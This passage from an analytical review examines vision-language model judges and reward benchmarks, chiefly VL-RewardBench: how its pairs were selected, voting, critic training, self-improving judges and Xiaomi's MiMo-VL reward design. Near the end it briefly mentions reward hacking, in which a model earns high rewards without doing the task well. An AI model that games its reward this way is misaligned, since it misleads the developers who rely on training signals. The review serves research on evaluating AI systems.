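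Qwen2-VL-72B's score deserves particular caution. The model answered 49.2% of MMMU-Pro's ten-option questions correctly in tests by Yue and colleagues, almost the same as the 49.4% for an earlier version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. But as a judge on VL-RewardBench, it scored nearly 20 points lower than Gemini. Some of that gap could come from mistakes it shares with Qwen2-VL-7B.

VL-RewardBench estimates how often a judge is right on pairs that small VLMs get wrong but people find clear, not how often it would mislabel an ordinary dataset. The 932 filtered pairs are about 1% of the original pool, so Gemini-1.5-Pro's mistakes on them would add less than half a percentage point to its error rate on the whole pool. Its score of 62.5% would be much too low as an estimate of its general reliability.

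Judges' scores depend on how the pairs are chosen. Yasunaga and colleagues did not select pairs that small judges had got wrong, and most of the judges they tested scored above 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 72%. Still, the hard pairs probably matter more than their share of the pool suggests, because as VLMs improve, two answers from the same model will more often differ only in a detail, and developers will need judges that can detect it.

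### Does a good score mean a useful judge?

Li and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and a judge picks one. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B each generated eight answers to every MMMU-Pro question, and six judges each chose among them by comparing pairs. When GPT-4o was the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

Judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores brought larger gains. Pearson's *r*, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relationship, was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B's. The researchers concluded that the benchmark reliably predicts how well a judge will work in practical alignment tasks.

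This claim goes well beyond the evidence. With only six judges, the usual 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.914 runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. The second correlation adds little evidence because it comes from the same judges and questions.

MMMU-Pro also supplied some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs, so the two sides of the comparison overlap. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for text-only reward models, warned that this kind of reuse weakens claims that a benchmark predicts later performance. They used mostly new prompts from real users and evaluated 113 reward models. Scores still had a 0.87 correlation with best-of-16 results, which is good evidence that benchmark scores predict how well a text-only reward model selects answers.

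The correlation could largely reflect which judges are good at exams, because a judge that can solve an exam question only has to pick the answer that matches its own. Yue and colleagues reported that GPT-4o got 54.0% on the ten-option questions when answering by itself. This is similar to the 52.5% it got by choosing among a 7B model's answers, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same questions. The correlation is weaker evidence about captions or open-ended descriptions, which have no final answer to match.

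In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Yueying Li (a researcher at MIT and Cornell, not Lei Li), Fan and colleagues trained small scoring layers on top of frozen VLMs. They tested each scorer on captions as well as exam questions by using it to choose among 16 answers. Benchmark accuracy didn't predict which scorer would help most. The scorer that was best at choosing captions with fewer invented objects scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, while two that barely improved the captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%.

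These results may still be consistent with the earlier correlation. Lei Li's experiment included GPT-4o, which was far ahead of most judges of the time, whereas these scorers were only a few points apart. A benchmark can separate strong judges from weak ones and still be poor at distinguishing similar ones. Yueying Li's scorers also output a single number instead of comparing answers in words, so they may behave differently from prompted judges.

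None of this tests judges as a source of training labels, which is how VLFeedback had used GPT-4V. Errors in training labels carry over into the model trained on them, whereas a wrong pick among eight answers affects only that reply.

Research on text models suggests that a reward model's benchmark accuracy may not predict how well it works in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the model trained with it. Malik and colleagues trained a model with 17 reward models and found that results levelled off once a reward model was reasonably good. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they were built from a different base model than the one being trained.

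One explanation, from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that during reinforcement learning a reward model scores only answers from the model being trained, which may differ considerably from the benchmark's. This could easily happen with VL-RewardBench, where many rejected answers contain deliberately inserted errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no harm in training and a few help.

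Li and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would have meant having the six judges label the same set of answers, training one copy of a VLM on each judge's labels, and checking whether the copies ranked in the same order as the judges.

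## Where judges fail: three findings and their record to 2026

Li and colleagues also drew three conclusions from VL-RewardBench: judges fail more often at perception than at reasoning, asking a judge several times helps only some models, and training a model to judge helps a lot. The conclusion about training has held up best.

### Perception and reasoning

The annotators recorded the type of error in 895 of the filtered pairs they checked. In 531, the error was about whether an object was in the image. Another 184 had recognition errors, such as misread text or a misidentified scene, and most of the rest had wrong attributes or counts.

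The researchers then compared six judges' error rates on each type of pair. GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answer in 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B did so in 80.9% of the recognition pairs. On the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o-mini's error rate and the six-judge average were both 41.8%. Li and colleagues called perception the primary bottleneck.

Part of this gap comes from how they chose the pairs. They kept perception pairs that small VLMs had misjudged, but didn't filter the reasoning pairs this way. On random perception pairs from the same source datasets, judges make fewer mistakes than on the reasoning pairs. But random pairs include many easy ones, so this doesn't show that reasoning is the real weakness. A fair comparison would need perception and reasoning pairs selected in the same way.

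Gemini-1.5-Pro, the best judge of 2024, didn't fit the pattern even on the filtered pairs. It was more accurate on hallucination pairs (72.5%) than on reasoning pairs (64.2%).

Li and colleagues also expected increasing model size to improve perception more than reasoning. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters cut Qwen2-VL's error rate on counting from 74.1% to 55.9%. Reasoning error rates fell by only 6 percentage points on average across three model families, and Molmo's rose slightly. The researchers suggested that complex reasoning might need new architectures.

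Reasoning has since improved faster than perception, at least in Google's models. Wang, Huo and colleagues tested Gemini-3-Pro on the benchmark in *MSRL* (2026). The model scored 86.7% on reasoning, 22 points more than Gemini-1.5-Pro, but 78.9% on hallucination, a gain of only 6 points. The claim that judges are worse at perception than at reasoning therefore fits Gemini-3-Pro better than it fit Gemini-1.5-Pro.

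The best recent evidence for a perception gap comes from a test in which models answered questions rather than judged answers. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. At least one model in a panel had to have answered each question wrongly, whether or not it included an image, so the selection didn't single out perception as VL-RewardBench's did. On the original version of each question, the models averaged 98% in mathematics and algorithms and 83% in vision. People showed the opposite pattern on a larger pool of candidate questions, scoring 76% in mathematics and algorithms and 84% in vision.

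Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the causes, so the figure depends on an AI judge, but Gemini 4 Carbon's classification gave 72%. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%).

A VLM that misreads a picture when answering will probably misread it when judging too. But a judge also sees two candidate answers, and a disagreement between them can point to the detail that matters. The gap between vision and reasoning and language may also be closing. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on vision and 88.9% on reasoning and language, on a measure that requires 16 correct answers across four versions of a question.

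### Asking a judge more than once

Li and colleagues used five runs for their main scores, but they also tested other numbers of runs, from one to nine, taking the majority verdict each time. GPT-4o's macro average rose from 60.3% with one run to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. Going from one run to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's average by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6.

A short calculation shows how voting can do harm. Suppose a judge has probability *p* of being right about a particular pair, and its votes are independent. The majority of five votes is then right with probability

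10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

Voting removes a judge's occasional slips, but it also makes the judge more consistent in its usual mistakes. If a judge is right 60% of the time on a pair, voting raises that to 68%. If it is right 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%, and a judge at 50% stays there.

Li and colleagues took the losses as a sign that voting, which works well for text models, may not transfer directly to visual judgement. The filter is a simpler explanation, because it left pairs on which many open models are right less than half the time, and voting lowers accuracy under those conditions. The same judges might gain from voting on ordinary pairs, and testing them on the random sample would show whether they do.

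Real votes are also far from independent. If GPT-4o had a 60.3% chance of being right on every pair and its votes were independent, seven votes would raise its accuracy to about 72%. Its accuracy rose only 2.4 points, so it must usually have given the same verdict each time. The researchers had set the output's randomness low, which makes repetition more likely.

Later results agree with the calculation. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained a judge that was right roughly three-quarters of the time in each of three categories. Taking the majority of 16 votes raised its macro average from 75.9% to 77.5%, with gains in all three.

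A developer can also use the extra computation for longer reasoning before a single verdict. Kelly and colleagues found that this helped little in vision. When they raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. Across models, about half of the shortfall on that measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, which voting would not fix.

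### Training models to judge

Critic training means fine-tuning a VLM on examples of judging. Li and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-Critic, which other researchers had made from LLaVA-OneVision-7B. One version scores each answer separately, and the other compares two answers directly. Accuracy rose from 38.2% without critic training to 52.9% with separate scoring and 47.4% with direct comparison. Separate scoring did better on hallucination, while direct comparison reached 60.0% on reasoning. These figures exclude pairs for which the researchers couldn't extract a score from the model's output.

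The gain of 14.7 points was measured from an unusually low starting point, because another version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B was one of the filters. Replacing the untrained model's verdicts with coin flips would have gained 11.8 points, so the experiment couldn't show on its own that critic training produces good judgement.

Reward models released since then provide much stronger evidence. The scores below for Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR come from *Learning What Matters* (2026), which introduced VL-MDR. The other scores come from Wang, Huo and colleagues.

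| Judge | Trained to judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic (7B) | Yes | 54.6% | 38.3% | 59.1% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | No | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| Skywork-VL Reward (7B) | Yes | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 60.2% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| R1-Reward (7B) | Yes | 63.8% | 85.7% | 64.8% | 71.4% |
| VL-MDR (7B) | Yes | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 71.8% |
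| Gemini-3-Pro | No | 54.6% | 78.9% | 86.7% | 73.4% |
| MSRL (8B) | Yes | 75.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
| MSRL (8B), 16 votes | Yes | 76.5% | 79.3% | 76.8% | 77.5% |

A model with 8 billion parameters has the best score here, 15 points above the best of 2024. The newest commercial judge in the table, Gemini-3-Pro, is older than the Gemini 4 models that Kelly and colleagues tested. *Rationale Matters* (2026) reports that Proxy-GRM, a trained judge, was right on 93.1% of the hallucination pairs.

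These gains need not mean that the models interpret images better, because MSRL was trained mostly on text. Wang, Huo and colleagues first trained InternVL3.5-8B on about 400,000 text-only comparisons, rewarding it when its verdict matched the label and leaving the image encoder unchanged. They then trained it on 20,000 comparisons with captions in place of the pictures, and finally on 20,000 with the pictures themselves.

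A version trained on the same image data without the earlier stages scored 66.6%. The full method added 18.2 points on general pairs but only 3.7 on hallucination. The model apparently improved mostly at weighing two answers, a skill it could learn without pictures.

Yueying Li and colleagues found evidence that some VLMs pick up more from an image than their verdicts reflect. They added small scoring layers to frozen models and trained the layers on pairs of captions, one of which had details altered, such as a red fence changed to a blue one. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was right on 59.8% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs when it chose the answer to which it assigned the higher probability. The scoring layer raised its accuracy to 76.2%.

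Some of this may be because the scorer partly learned to recognise edited text. Many of the benchmark's rejected answers contain inserted errors, much like the altered captions. Other trained judges could have a related advantage, because the hallucination pairs come from public datasets that developers can train on.

### Results on other benchmarks

Judges have also improved on other benchmarks, but the best judge on one benchmark isn't always the best on another. In tests by Wang, Huo and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro averaged 91.1% on Multimodal RewardBench, which is larger than VL-RewardBench and whose pairs weren't selected because small models failed on them. MSRL, which beat Gemini-3-Pro on VL-RewardBench, averaged 80.5%, and GPT-4o averaged 74.9%.

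Multimodal RewardBench also has problems. Yueying Li and colleagues found that their 2-billion-parameter scorer got 99.8% on its safety pairs, while their 8-billion-parameter scorer got 18.7%. The two scorers had learned opposite preferences about length, and their safety scores mostly reflected those preferences.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench has only 170 samples, according to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), so a score of about 70% is uncertain by some 7 points either way. A useful second measure counts a prompt as correct only if the judge ranks every pair of its answers correctly, which is harder to achieve by luck.

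Some newer tests ask the judge to pick the best of four answers. In *You Only Judge Once* (2026), Skywork-VL Reward scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench and 74.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, but 52.9% and 46.7% on best-of-four tests with images and videos. Some of this drop is expected, because guessing gives 25% on these tests instead of 50%. If a judge was right on 74% of pairs and its errors were independent, it would favour the best answer over all three rivals only about 41% of the time.

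### Better models, better judges

Li and colleagues proposed a cycle they called co-evolution, in which stronger VLMs would make better judges, those judges would select better training data, and that data would produce still stronger VLMs. They based the idea on the correlation between VL-RewardBench scores and best-of-N results on MMMU-Pro.

One objection is that a judge can't correct a mistake it shares with the model it is training. GPT-4V overlooked a clock in VLFeedback. If the model in training also tends to miss clocks, a judge that makes the same mistake would penalise the answers in which the model did notice one. The next judge, built from that model, would then be more likely to repeat the error.

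Models share many of their mistakes. In Kelly and colleagues' test, failures clustered on particular versions of a question. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle, though they rarely failed its other three versions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models into eleven causes. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Two models can miss the same visual cue and still give different wrong answers, so this figure overstates how often a judge would endorse another model's error. The overlap still makes it risky to rely on one VLM to catch another's mistakes.

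Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, tested part of the cycle by having Llama-3.2-11B create its own judging examples. For open questions, the model wrote one answer and inserted errors into another. For questions with a short answer, it answered 16 times, and the researchers treated the most common answer as the better one. The model then judged each pair in both orders. The researchers trained it only on the explanations that led to the expected verdict both times, then repeated the process.

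After four rounds, its macro average on VL-RewardBench had risen from 38.3% to 53.8%. Hallucination accuracy rose from 30.4% to 52.9% after two rounds, fell to 42.6% after the third, and recovered to 51.4% after the fourth. On Multimodal RewardBench, safety accuracy hardly moved, from 31.7% to 32.9%; the researchers hadn't generated any harmful content to train it on.

This is encouraging for the cycle, but it leaves the hardest part of the objection unanswered. When a model has just inserted an error, the researchers know which answer is worse without relying on the model's ability to read the image. They have no such assurance that the most common short answer is right, and it will be wrong wherever the model is consistently wrong. Lin and colleagues also found a case in which the judge chose the right answer because of its style and overlooked a transcription error in the other answer.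 Their filter would keep the judge's explanation as a good example.

Their experiment improved a judge, not the model that a judge helps to train. Yueying Li and colleagues trained a model with one round of DPO on its own captions. Before training, 44.6% of the captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. Training on pairs chosen by their scorer reduced this to 39.0%, while training on randomly chosen pairs reduced it to 41.2%. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the scorer's choices. The researchers concluded that they hadn't yet shown that the scorer affected the model.

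### MiMo-VL: combining judges with rules

Li's next large project was MiMo-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model described in Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025). It used both AI judgements and rewards that don't need a judge. The selected publications in Li's February 2026 CV include no paper on reward models after VL-RewardBench.

For tasks with a definite answer, simple rules set the reward. A program checks the answer to a math problem or compares a count with the correct number. When the model must draw a box around an object, the reward depends on how well the box overlaps the correct one. These rules cover some perception tasks that are difficult for judges, such as counting and locating objects.

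Open-ended answers have no such check, so Xiaomi trained two reward models, one for text and one for prompts with images. MiMo-VL and several other VLMs wrote answers, and "an advanced VLM" ranked them in pairs. Xiaomi calls this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the preference labels came from a model, as they had in VLFeedback. The technical report doesn't name that model or give its rate of agreement with people. The developers trained the reward models and MiMo-VL on the same prompts to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing the task well.

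During training, a router sends each answer to the appropriate rule or reward model, which returns a reward between 0 and 1. MiMo-VL writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the training compares each reward *r* with the others in the group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers to a counting question is right, and it earns 1 while the others earn 0. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right, their rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from, so the developers dropped visual reasoning problems that the model already solved more than 90% of the time.

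This stage raised accuracy on CountBench, a counting test, from 87.0% to 90.4%, and the score for locating events in videos from 38.5% to 50.0%. But accuracy on Video-MMMU, which tests learning from educational videos, fell from 53.1% to 43.3%. As a judge on VL-RewardBench, MiMo-VL improved only from 61.9% to 62.7%, about level with GPT-4o. Xiaomi also reported a gain of more than 22 points in a rating of user preference, though the rating was based on comparisons made by GPT-4o.

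When Xiaomi trained its model on every skill at once, it found it hard to match the results of separate training on individual tasks. Training on reasoning tasks made the model's answers longer, while training on counting and locating objects made them shorter. The developers suspected that differences in task difficulty and the risk of reward hacking also contributed, but they were still looking for the cause.
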